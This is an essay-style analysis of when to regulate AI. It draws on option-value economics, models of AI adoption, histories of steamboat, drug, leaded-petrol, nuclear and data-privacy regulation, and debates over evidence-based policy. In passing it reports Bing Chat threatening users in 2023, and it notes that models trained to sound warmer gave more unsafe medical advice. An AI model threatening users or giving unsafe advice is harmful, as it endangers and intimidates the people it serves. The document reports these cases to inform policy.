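Shavell compared the two systems at a single moment, but a government deciding whether to wait expects to know more next year. Economists have a way to estimate the value of waiting for that knowledge.

Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), asked when to develop a wilderness whose value is still uncertain. Nobody can undo the development, but an owner who preserves the land can still develop it later. That option is worth something even to an owner who doesn't mind risk, because new information is useful only if the owner can still act on it. The French economist Claude Henry published the same idea that year.

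The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives an example of a forest over two periods. Keeping the forest for both periods is worth 320 if it turns out to hold valuable genetic material and 60 if it doesn't. Keeping it for the first period and clearing it in the second is worth 140 either way. If the two outcomes are equally likely, committing now to keep the forest for both periods is worth 190 on average. Waiting to find out, then keeping the forest in the good case and clearing it in the bad one, is worth 230 on average. So clearing it now makes sense only if that is worth more than 230, rather than the 190 threshold from a simple comparison with keeping it permanently.

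This argument favours delaying whichever step is irreversible, so applying it to AI means deciding whether that step is the rule or the technology. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) showed that the same problem can involve both kinds of irreversibility. A power company cannot recover the money it spends on scrubbers even if the pollution proves harmless, which is a reason to wait, but greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time, which is a reason to act early. Likewise, an AI company that has rebuilt its testing to satisfy a statute cannot get the money back, and nobody can recall published model weights.

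In Pindyck's simplest case, a government that faces no uncertainty should cut emissions once the lifetime harm from one more unit equals the cost of preventing it. If that harm instead changes at random and the rule is permanent, the government should wait until the harm is γ/(γ − 1) times that cost, where γ is a number above 1 that shrinks as uncertainty grows. With a discount rate of 4 percent and a harm that has no trend but typically moves by about 20 percent a year, γ is 2, so the harm has to reach twice the cost of preventing it before the rule is worth adopting.

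This result applies to pollution that accumulates gradually. Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, notes that irreversible policy costs have often outweighed irreversible damage in such studies, and he has re-examined the question for problems with a tipping point. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes a trade-off in climate policy that also applies to AI. Waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is worth more when they learn slowly and a tipping point may come quickly.

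The OECD chapter adds that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. This is a difficulty for Cochrane, who holds that nobody can foresee what a new technology will do. Waiting helps only if officials learn what they need to know in the meantime. In his account, they usually learn it from the harm itself, so that harm should be counted against waiting.

### Do regulators learn from use or from the passage of time?

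Economists have also modelled how fast society should adopt an AI technology that might turn out to be dangerous. They have reached opposite conclusions, mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn of the danger.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. In its numerical example, there is a 20 percent chance that the new technology will lead to a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors that have switched by then cannot switch back. People learn about the risk simply because time passes. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one, from 20 percent at the start to about 8 percent after 20 years.

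A sector should switch once the extra output this year is greater than the expected loss from getting stuck. At the start, the chance of a disaster in a given year is 1 percent, and the chance of getting stuck is 0.5 percent. At the growth and discount rates in the example, a sector that can never return to the old technology loses the equivalent of 50 years of its current output. Even in the least dangerous sector, the new technology must therefore produce 25 percent more than the old one to justify switching. After 20 years without a disaster, about 11 percent more is enough.

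In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 if it improves 1.8 points faster. The better technology spreads more slowly because they assume the damage grows with the technology's abilities. In the faster case, damage grows by 3.8 percent a year. They discount the future at 4 percent, so permanent damage counts for 500 times its first-year amount, compared with about 71 times in the slower case.

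Their *Online Appendix* (2024) drops the assumption that damage grows as the technology improves. Faster progress then favours faster adoption, and the whole process is much quicker. They think growing damage is the more natural assumption for AI, since a more capable system is more dangerous in the wrong hands. That is plausible for cyberattacks, but the 40 and 60 years are not forecasts.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) instead assumes that regulators learn from real use. In his two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance of finding out during the first period equals the share of possible adoption that has taken place, so it rises from zero with no adoption to 100% with full adoption.

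Suppose, for illustration, that AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, does damage of 4 per period if it is harmful, and the second period counts for 0.9 of the first. Without any learning, adoption is worthwhile if the chance of harm, μ, is below 25 percent. If adoption is reversible, people can try AI fully and stop if it proves harmful. The expected net benefit is then 1 − 4μ + 0.9(1 − μ), which is positive if μ is below about 39 percent. (The January 2024 draft's formula for this limit gives 61 percent because of a sign error.) So a government should sometimes allow full adoption even though it expects a loss at first, because it will learn whether AI is harmful.

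If adoption is irreversible, the same numbers justify much more caution, because society would bear any damage in both periods. Immediate full adoption then makes sense only if the chance of harm is below about 15 percent. Above that, a government that still expects more benefit than damage should start with partial adoption. One that expects slightly more damage than benefit, and would otherwise have refused AI altogether, may allow a little in order to learn.

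The table shows Gans's results for the first period, compared with a world where no learning is possible. He calls learning without use "lab learning", which is the kind Acemoglu and Lensman assume.

| How regulators learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From real use | Adopt faster | Slower if optimistic; faster or unchanged if pessimistic |
| Without real use | No change | Slower if optimistic; no change if pessimistic |

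Neither assumption fits every harm. A developer can test before release whether a model finds flaws in software, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but not how ten years of chatbots will change the way children study. Gans uses education as an example of a field where laboratory evidence may mislead, because AI could discourage pupils at first and later give them better ways to learn. Acemoglu and Lensman also use education as an example, because schools may be unable to withdraw the technology once it has spread. They could both be right, which would put education in the top right cell of the table, where the best policy depends on how optimistic one was to begin with.

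Faster adoption in Gans's sense also involves regulators who watch for harm and cut back use when they find it, so it is not the same as leaving AI alone. If nobody monitors for harm, or nobody has the power to withdraw a product, early use loses its main benefit.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) puts both kinds of learning into one model. The developer learns by scaling up a technology and by letting time pass, and may know more than the regulator. In the earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), the regulator must also choose a policy without knowing what developers have privately discovered. *Technology Speed Limits* proves that society gets the best worst-case guarantee from an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology may expand in each period based on the evidence so far. Among the policies with that guarantee, the speed limit is the only one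 the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a great deal. They leave open where the limit should be. People on both sides could therefore accept the theorem, since a limit that allowed no growth would amount to a pause and one too high to affect anybody would amount to waiting.

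### Two illustrations

The numbers in both examples are invented. In the first, a rule costs 10 a year and would prevent a harm that has a 0.1 probability of occurring during the year. Waiting a year saves 10 but adds an expected loss of 0.1 × D, where D is the part of the damage that later action could not undo. Waiting therefore costs less than acting early only if D is below 100. Damage that is cheap to repair adds little to D, even if it looks severe at first.

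Option value raises the limit. Suppose the rule also costs 30 to set up, and there is an even chance that the year's evidence will show it to be unnecessary. Waiting then saves another 15 on average, so it is the better choice if the irreparable damage, D, is below 250. The limit is even more sensitive to the probability of harm, which is the number people know least about when the harm is catastrophic. In the original example, a probability of 0.001 would raise the limit from 100 to 10,000. If the unit is a million dollars, a $10 million rule against a 1-in-1,000 risk is worth having this year if the irreparable damage would exceed $10 billion.

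In the second example, harm has already begun at 1 unit a month, and a rule stops it after 24 months. If the harm stays constant, the total is 24 units. If it grows steadily, the total is about 52 units when it doubles every 12 months and about 130 when it doubles every 6 months. For a doubling time of k months, the total is (k / ln 2) × (2^(24/k) − 1).

| Growth of the harm | Total if the rule arrives after 12 months | Total if it arrives after 24 months | Monthly harm by month 24 |
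|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 12 | 24 | 1 |
| Doubles every 12 months | 17 | 52 | 4 |
| Doubles every 6 months | 26 | 130 | 16 |

A rule that takes effect a year sooner prevents half of the constant harm but four fifths of the fastest-growing harm. The cases are hard to tell apart early on, because after six months the constant harm totals 6 and the fastest-growing harm about 9, and a legislator could easily attribute that difference to better reporting.

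No harm keeps doubling forever, and the growth rate of real AI harms has to be measured. If a harm grows only because more people use the product, the benefits probably grow too, so the totals overstate the case for acting early. The example also doesn't apply to a disaster that happens all at once, for which the first calculation is a better guide.

### What the models leave out

The probabilities in these models are mostly guesses. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20 percent by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser disasters. They stress how uncertain such values are.

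Gans assumes that there is only one government and that firms make no separate decisions. With many governments, each can learn from what happens elsewhere and so has a reason to let another country go first. Acemoglu and Lensman include firms, and find that firms adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. But their model assumes that the officials who correct this with taxes or temporary bans act purely in the public interest, so it leaves out the regulatory capture that worries Cochrane.

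Besides allowing learning, a slower pace can give people time to build safeguards and institutions. Koh and Sanguanmoo mention this, and their result still holds when they add it to their model. In Gans's argument, getting better at limiting damage makes early use less harmful, but it also leaves less to gain from discovering the harm early. In the reversible case, he finds that learning then gives less reason to speed up adoption.

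Some rules, such as a duty to report test results, produce information themselves. These models leave that out, because in them knowledge comes only from use or from time. This is their most important omission for the timing of a rule. Suppose a reporting duty costs 1 a year in the first illustration, where the full rule costs 10. If the improvement the reports make to later decisions is worth more than 1 a year on average, the duty is worth its cost even in a year when no harm occurs, and postponing it gains nothing.

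## What happened when other technologies were regulated early or late?

People on both sides also argue from the history of other technologies. Brian Williamson, a consultant writing for CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, says the regulators of steam and electricity "didn't rush". In his account, they waited until particular uses proved dangerous and then regulated those uses, for example with rail safety rules. Meanwhile, the technologies raised incomes and life expectancy. He wants governments to treat AI the same way.

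### Rules that came after the deaths

The history of American steamboats fits Williamson's account of the order of events. Robert Fulton's boat began running on the Hudson in 1807, and for the next 31 years federal law had no safety rules for steamboats, although their boilers often exploded. On 25 April 1838 all four boilers of the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati, and about 150 of the 260 to 280 passengers died or went missing. Congress passed a steamboat safety law ten weeks later.

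The first federal steamboat safety law was poorly designed. It told inspectors to check that boilers were safe without saying what counted as safe. Local judges had to find the inspectors, and many people who understood boilers were disqualified because they had money in the business. In July 1852 the *Henry Clay* burned after racing a rival down the Hudson with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, and at least 70 people died. Congress passed a much more detailed law 33 days later. It specified boiler materials and required pressure tests and licences for pilots and engineers, but it still left enforcement to local officials. In 1865 the *Sultana*, badly overloaded and with a poorly repaired boiler, exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,700 people. Congress created a national inspection service in 1871, 64 years after Fulton's first steamboat trips.

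Congress spent the 33 years after 1838 learning how to write and enforce a boiler law. Everyone already knew that boilers exploded, so ignorance of the danger explains little of the delay. Congress could hardly have learned this without having a law, because officials learn part of what they need to know by putting a first, imperfect rule into practice.

Schwarz's example, the driving licence, doesn't fit his argument very well. From 1893, the Paris police required drivers to hold a certificate of competence. The city had very few cars then, and ten years later France was making nearly half of the world's cars. The certificate may not have saved many lives, but it evidently didn't stop the industry from growing. Britain began selling licences in 1904 but didn't require a driving test until 1935, the year it brought back a speed limit.

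American drug law better supports waiting. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 forbade false statements about a medicine's ingredients, but nobody had to show that a medicine was safe before selling it. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company made an "elixir" by dissolving sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company had checked the elixir's flavour but not its toxicity, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize it only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. FDA inspectors recovered nearly all of the 240 gallons.

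A bill to replace the 1906 Act had been stuck in Congress since 1933. The deaths prompted Congress to act within nine months, and legislators used what they had learned from them to improve the bill's drug provisions. From June 1938, manufacturers had to give the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

But the rule's greatest success came later, against a harm nobody had foreseen. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, used the 1938 law to hold up approval of thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She wanted better safety data, and one of her early worries was nerve damage. Thalidomide turned out to cause severe birth defects, in about 10,000 children worldwide but very few in the United States. This is a problem for Cochrane's argument that regulators cannot make useful rules for dangers they cannot foresee, because the 1938 law made companies look for dangers without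 regulators having to predict them.

Leaded petrol took far longer to correct. American companies began selling it in 1923, and in October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a refinery in New Jersey. The following year, public health scientists warned that exhaust fumes might slowly poison the public. A government committee found no good grounds for a ban and recommended more research, which was left largely to the industry. The Environmental Protection Agency first ordered cuts in lead in 1973, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to control other pollutants. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

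The first cuts came almost fifty years after the warning, and the ban more than seventy years after it. The average blood lead level in Americans fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990, so exposure was easy to reduce once the government tried, but the damage to the brains of people exposed as children was mostly permanent.

### Rules that came early or weighed heavily

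Britain's red flag law, Andreessen's example of a foolish early rule, was partly a response to accidents. The 1865 Act limited steam-powered road locomotives to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. It required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Some locomotives weighed 14 tons, and members of Parliament had heard about deaths the machines had already caused. Carriage and railway businesses also lobbied for strict limits on a competitor.

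The law's worst fault was that it applied the same rules to a one-ton car as to a 14-ton traction engine. Even after Parliament dropped the flag, someone still had to walk in front, and the speed limit did not rise to 14 miles an hour until 1896. Some writers blame the Act for setting Britain back three decades and losing it the lead in car making. The Act delayed petrol cars by at most ten years, since Karl Benz did not patent his until 1886, though it may have delayed steam carriages by the full thirty.

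Nuclear power is a stronger example of costly regulation. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined 107 American plants and found that construction costs more than doubled with each doubling of the country's total nuclear capacity. Even when builders repeated a standard design, the first plant was the cheapest in three of the four designs studied.

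The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* attributes much of this to two revisions of the rules. The first followed a 1971 court decision that subjected reactors to a new environmental law. Plants completed under the revised rules took more than two years longer and cost about 25 percent more. The second followed the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Plants under construction at the time and finished later had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants.

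A before-and-after comparison cannot show that regulation caused all of that increase, because wages and material prices were also rising quickly. The Breakthrough Institute accepts that these played a part, as did the lack of standard designs. Costs had also started rising well before either revision. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs*, they rose 15 to 20 percent between March 1967 and March 1968. Labour and materials accounted for about 6 percentage points of that rise, and the other causes included changing interpretations of the safety requirements.

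Eash-Gates and colleagues find that indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72 percent of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. Regulation caused some of these indirect costs. The government database they used lists new safety rules, and the constant redesign and rework that followed from them, among the reasons for the rise. The cost of the containment building, a major component, had more than doubled by 2017, and they conclude that safety rules explain only part of that increase. Regulation was clearly a large cause of the overall increase, but nobody has isolated its share.

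Utilities had lost interest before the accident for reasons other than regulation. By late 1975 they had deferred 122 of 191 planned plants because borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected.

Nuclear power is an odd example to use against early regulation, because its most expensive rules came after an accident, at Three Mile Island. The accident was mild for public health, exposing about two million people nearby to an average dose equal to a sixth of a chest X-ray. A government that waits for an incident can still overreact to it, and in this case the overreaction probably led to more pollution from the coal plants that nuclear power would have replaced.

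Genetically modified crops are a clearer case of regulation before observed harm. The European Union approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004, although nobody had shown that those already on sale had harmed anyone. The World Trade Organization ruled in 2006 that the EU had delayed unduly. By then many European countries had their own bans, and European farmers still grow only one such crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize found mostly in Spain. The US National Academies of Sciences reviewed the evidence in 2016 and found no sign that the crops on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones. Modified crops have still entered Europe's food supply, because farmers there feed their animals imported modified soya.

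### How many alarms were false?

Anyone can pick cases to suit an argument. Hansen and Tickner tried to be more systematic in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency. They searched the literature and interviewed experts to collect 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation or an unfounded scare. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the risk didn't exist. The 88 cases divide as follows.

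| How they classed the case | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Alarm on which no regulator acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were food irradiation, Southern corn leaf blight, and swine flu. Only saccharin and irradiation involved restrictions on a product or technology. In the corn case, the US government got farmers to plant more in 1971 because it expected the blight to return.

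In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu after an outbreak at an army base in which one soldier died. About 40 million people had the vaccine, and the epidemic never came. By mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and they stopped the programme. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. Others thought that distributing it would then take too long, since in the 1957 flu pandemic only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before large outbreaks began. Anyone who designs an if-then rule for AI must also estimate how long the response will take after the warning.

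In their chapter, Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precaution where it is warranted. Cox's *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) had already criticized the journal article on which the chapter is based, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner's *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). Cox argued that a risk could count as "real" under the article's criteria even if nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example if deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions were treated as true values, or ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. Such criteria would make false alarms hard to find even if there were many.

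Excluding the 11 alarms that led to no regulation leaves 77 cases, and 4 of 77 is about 5 percent. The 32 undecided cases matter even more. If regulators had acted in all of them and every one proved harmless, the share would be 47 percent. Genetically modified organisms are among the undecided cases, but Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, used the review to answer American complaints about Europe's policy on them.

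Neither percentage measures how often precaution goes wrong, because the sample includes only cases that critics had complained about, and nobody knows how many other rules were needless. The definition of a false alarm also leaves out rules that are too strict for a real risk, so nuclear power could have been regulated at ten times the sensible cost without counting as one. The review is decent evidence that popular lists of "unfounded scares" are unreliable, but it provides little evidence about the cost of early regulation.

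### What Europe's data law cost

Economists have tried to measure that loss for the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It replaced a weaker directive from 1995 and imposed duties on firms whether or not they had harmed anyone. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47 percent.

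They argue that the apps that were never launched matter more than the apps that left, most of which had few users. Developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a rule that discourages half of new apps will also prevent many successful ones. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the number of new apps overall. Using a model of demand, they estimate that the law would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third. They are trying to measure the loss that Andreessen and Cochrane worry about, which comes from products that are never released.

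A response from the University of Oxford (2022) disputes the first result. Google was removing old and low-quality apps from its store in 2018, and Apple's store had no similar drop in the number of apps. The timing also fits poorly with the economists' theory, which predicts that existing apps would leave only when the law took effect. More than 600,000 had left Google's store by the end of April, before the law applied.

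The fall in new apps is better supported, because it also happened in Apple's store, where Google's purge can't explain it. But the law covered any app with European users, which left no unaffected group to compare against, and a maturing market could explain some of the decline. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. This is direct evidence of an effect, though a much smaller one than 47 percent.

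*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) used a large cloud provider's records to compare EU firms with similar American firms that operated only in the United States. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU firms stored 26 percent less data than the American ones. The estimated cost of using data had risen by 22 percent, but because data is a small part of most firms' expenses, total production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent, depending on the industry. That still came to about €18 billion a year. The cost of data rose less for larger firms, which fits the worry that general rules favour incumbents.

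The two studies can both be roughly right. A rule that deters a lone developer may barely affect an established manufacturer, and Demirer and colleagues did not try to measure lost innovation. Neither study estimates the value of the privacy people gained.

### What made late correction cheap or dear

Regulation was easier when people could see the harm and trace it to its source. Elixir sulfanilamide killed people within days, and every bottle came from one company. Leaded petrol slightly lowered the intelligence of millions of children, but no single child's loss could be traced to it, so the evidence had to come from statistics. Visible harm wasn't enough by itself, however. Britain counted its road deaths every year and still abolished its speed limits in 1931, because many influential people liked driving fast.

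As these products spread, they did more harm and became harder to remove. If Massengill had sold its elixir nationally for a year, inspectors could not have collected it bottle by bottle. Leaded gasoline spread for fifty years while refineries and engine makers designed their products around it, and the United States then took another 23 years to go from the first cuts to the ban.

In 1937, recalling a poisonous medicine saved more lives than the new drug law could have, because the law came eight months later. The recall worked because the poison was in bottles that inspectors could find. In principle, an overcautious rule is easier to withdraw than a dangerous product, and Hansen and Tickner suggest that regulators can catch such mistakes quickly, but correction was slow in two of their four cases. The FDA withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968 and allowed no further foods until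 1983, and saccharin carried its cancer warning from 1977 to 2000. Still, people could buy other sweeteners while the saccharin warning was in place.

The longest delays came where companies controlled the evidence. For about forty years, the leading American authority on the safety of leaded petrol was Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory depended on money from the companies that made and sold the additive. He insisted that critics prove harm before anyone restricted it, as tobacco companies later did. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* has a chapter on leaded petrol, and UN-SPIDER's *Early Warning*, a summary of the collection, says that in many cases people suppressed or ignored the early signs. The agency chose mostly cases in which the warnings proved right, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often warnings are right. But it does suggest that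 a government should not expect to learn about a harm by waiting when companies control the evidence. The results of tests on an unreleased AI model belong by default to the company that built it, which could hide them in a way that no steamboat owner could have hidden the explosion of the *Moselle*.

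## What evidence short of actual harm can justify a rule?

In 2024 the debate over waiting became a debate about evidence. Academics, executives and politicians called for "evidence-based" AI policy. The newsletter Transformer observed that many of them also opposed SB 1047 and doubted that AI models might someday cause a catastrophe. Their opponents also wanted evidence, but the two sides disagreed about what counts as evidence before any harm occurs and how much of it is enough to justify a rule.

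### What does AI add to existing risks?

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, set one of the strictest standards in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024). He wrote that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk compared with earlier computer systems. He cited internet worms as a past threat that did call for new policy, but thought the discussion of AI was still about hypotheticals. Many people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, he wrote, yet far more powerful models had since been in use for years with little effect on security threats. He also saw no meaningful example of deepfakes skewing the 2024 US presidential election.

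Casado's firm invests in technology companies, so his examples of failed predictions are worth checking. They hold up fairly well, and anyone who forecasts harm from AI should have to account for them. But they are evidence about models from 2024 and earlier, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and its hacking ability less than a year and a half after he wrote.

His definition is also unusually narrow. He counts only a new class of risk that requires a fundamental change in policy, whereas the usual definition covers any added risk. If AI let criminals run ten times as many scams, the added harm would be large, but his definition would exclude it because fraud is not a new class of risk.

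Researchers can measure marginal risk in the broader sense before anyone gets hurt. They can give one group of novices an AI model and another only a search engine, ask both to do a harmless task that resembles a step in making a pathogen, and compare how far each group gets. Casado's demand is therefore easier to meet than Schwarz's, because a government could satisfy it with research instead of waiting for actual harm.

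But the result depends on the baseline. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some companies state the risk they will tolerate as marginal risk, the amount a new model adds to the risk from existing models or other technologies. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Marginal risk is BS*, calls this "yet another excuse to keep building dangerous AI systems". If five companies sell models that are equally good at helping someone build a weapon, withdrawing one would change little, since the buyer could turn to the other four. Each company could truthfully report a marginal risk near zero, even though the five together might be very dangerous. A regulator whose rule covers all five should consider the risk they add together.

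In September 2024, days before California's governor vetoed SB 1047, 17 researchers published an academic version of the demand for evidence, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They would use a better baseline, comparing AI with existing technologies such as search engines, so that one dangerous model cannot be used to excuse the next. They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet a high standard, but they did not say which policies are highly committal or how high the standard is.

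Their principle resembles option value, but they apply it only to rules and set no standard of evidence for irreversible steps by developers, such as publishing a model's weights. While waiting for evidence, they asked for more transparency, suggested that a registry of capable models might help, and proposed an early warning system combining laboratory tests with monitoring of real use.

By July 2025 the same 17 researchers, joined by three leaders of an expert report for California, had gone further. They wrote that policymakers should act even while the evidence is thin, and should require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices to both governments and the public.

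### Rules that produce evidence

That later position is close to what their sharpest critics had argued in February. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the available evidence is biased, so a government that simply acts on it will neglect some risks.

One cause of bias in the evidence is selective disclosure. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, which other developers could have learned from. Another cause is that researchers study what they can measure. It is fairly easy to train a language model not to insult a demographic group, and to check that it no longer does. Subtler bias in how the model describes people is harder to detect and persists after such training. A third problem affects harms that have never occurred. The space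 shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed in 1986, and that record helped engineers neglect safety warnings.

Casper and colleagues also found an incentive not to create evidence at all. They quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a design flaw can later help a plaintiff in court. The threat of liability may therefore discourage staff from putting their worries in writing, which is another drawback of relying on lawsuits until regulation arrives.

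The bias can also make AI look more dangerous. Anthropic published alarming test results for Mythos Preview, and a company may benefit when people think its model is extraordinarily powerful. Selective disclosure makes the public evidence unreliable, and that evidence could either understate or overstate the danger.

Casper and colleagues conclude that the first rules should produce evidence. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food law, for example, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Ignorance about AI's risks may be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but like Ball and Ramakrishnan, they see it as a reason to adopt rules that produce information. They list 15 objectives for such rules, none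 of which requires predicting which harm will occur. The table lists seven of them and assesses what officials could learn from each and whether it could slow a company down.

| Duty or protection | What officials could learn | Could it delay a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of frontier models, whether or not the company releases them | Which models exist, including those in internal use | No |
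| Internal risk assessments | Which dangers the company itself looked for and found | Only if the report is due before release |
| Independent risk assessments | Whether the company's tests are sound | Yes, if assessors need weeks of access |
| Monitoring reports after release | How people actually use and misuse the model | No |
| Incident reports | How often systems fail dangerously, including near misses if the duty covers them | No |
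| Protection for whistleblowers | What the company left out of its reports | No |
| Power for courts to compare a developer's documents with those of its peers | Which precautions are normal in the industry | No |

The two types of rule overlap more than their definitions suggest. A process rule that bars a company from releasing a model until an outside assessor finishes causes the same kind of delay as an approval requirement. Under the process rule, however, officials could not refuse permission after reading the assessment.

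Casper and colleagues think the burden would be modest, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to the most demanding practices on the list. They also answer the objection that reports could lead to stricter laws later, saying this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers. The second reply is convincing about new laws, but a critic like Cochrane could still worry that officials would use a register to put informal pressure on the companies in it. That is a reason to specify what the reports must contain and who may see them.

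### Does the tobacco comparison hold?

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* also links calls for more evidence to the campaigns that delayed action on tobacco and climate change. Casper and colleagues print three similar-sounding quotations with the subject removed and invite readers to guess who said what. One is from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about smoking, one from a 1990 paper against drastic climate action, and one from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047. Casper and colleagues add that five of the 17 researchers behind the 2024 statement, including a vice president of AI research at Meta, had company ties that it did not disclose. When the group wrote again in July 2025, it listed its members' ties.

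Those ties are a reason to examine the statement closely, but neither they nor its resemblance to things tobacco's defenders said can make it false. People ask for more evidence when they want to stall, but also when the evidence is weak. Telling these cases apart requires looking at what people knew at the time.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the governor requested in the month of his veto, describes how much was known about smoking by 1965. Studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, a 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found a death rate 52 percent higher among smokers, and the US Surgeon General formally confirmed the lung cancer link in 1964. The doctor who testified in 1965 was asking for evidence that already existed. Nobody had comparable evidence of an AI catastrophe in 2024, and experts who looked at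 the same partial evidence disagreed about whether such risks were months or decades away.

The tobacco comparison works better as an argument for disclosure. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but in public they stressed the uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on the packet, partly because the companies had lobbied against anything stronger. Officials who had seen the companies' research would have had much better grounds to insist on more. The California report draws this lesson, but says it does not assume AI companies have the same motives. Several of them, unlike the tobacco companies, have warned the public about their own products.

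### Forecasts, simulations and the evidence dilemma

Rishi Bommasani, first author of the 2024 statement, was also a lead writer of the California report. The report counts predictions, simulations and comparisons with past cases as evidence alongside observed harm. It gives the example that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive harm.

The example is correct but easy, because physicists have tested the theory behind that prediction in many other ways. No equally well-tested theory predicts how much a chatbot would help a novice make a pathogen. The California report notes that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on one test. That score is good evidence of the model's knowledge but weaker evidence of danger, because making a virus also takes materials and laboratory skill. The *International AI Safety Report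 2026* says it is still difficult to judge how much material barriers hold people back.

Forecasts deserve more weight when the method behind them has made accurate predictions before, as climate models have. According to the California report, ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. A government that acted on those projections would have had sound evidence before most of the harm occurred.

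Theory can also show that a danger is imaginary. During the Manhattan Project, scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule this out by calculation because no safe experiment could settle it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, uses this case to explain why some harms need precaution. The case also counts against dismissing theoretical evidence altogether, because anyone who did so would have had no way to approve the first nuclear test.

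The evidence dilemma is hard because good evidence about AI tends to arrive late. The 2026 edition of the international report traces the dilemma to two causes. Developers don't disclose some of what they know, such as what safety problems arose in training, and some things nobody knows yet. For example, when researchers trained language models to sound warmer, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests stayed similar. Process rules can help directly with the first cause but help much less with the second, because a company cannot report a danger that its tests miss.

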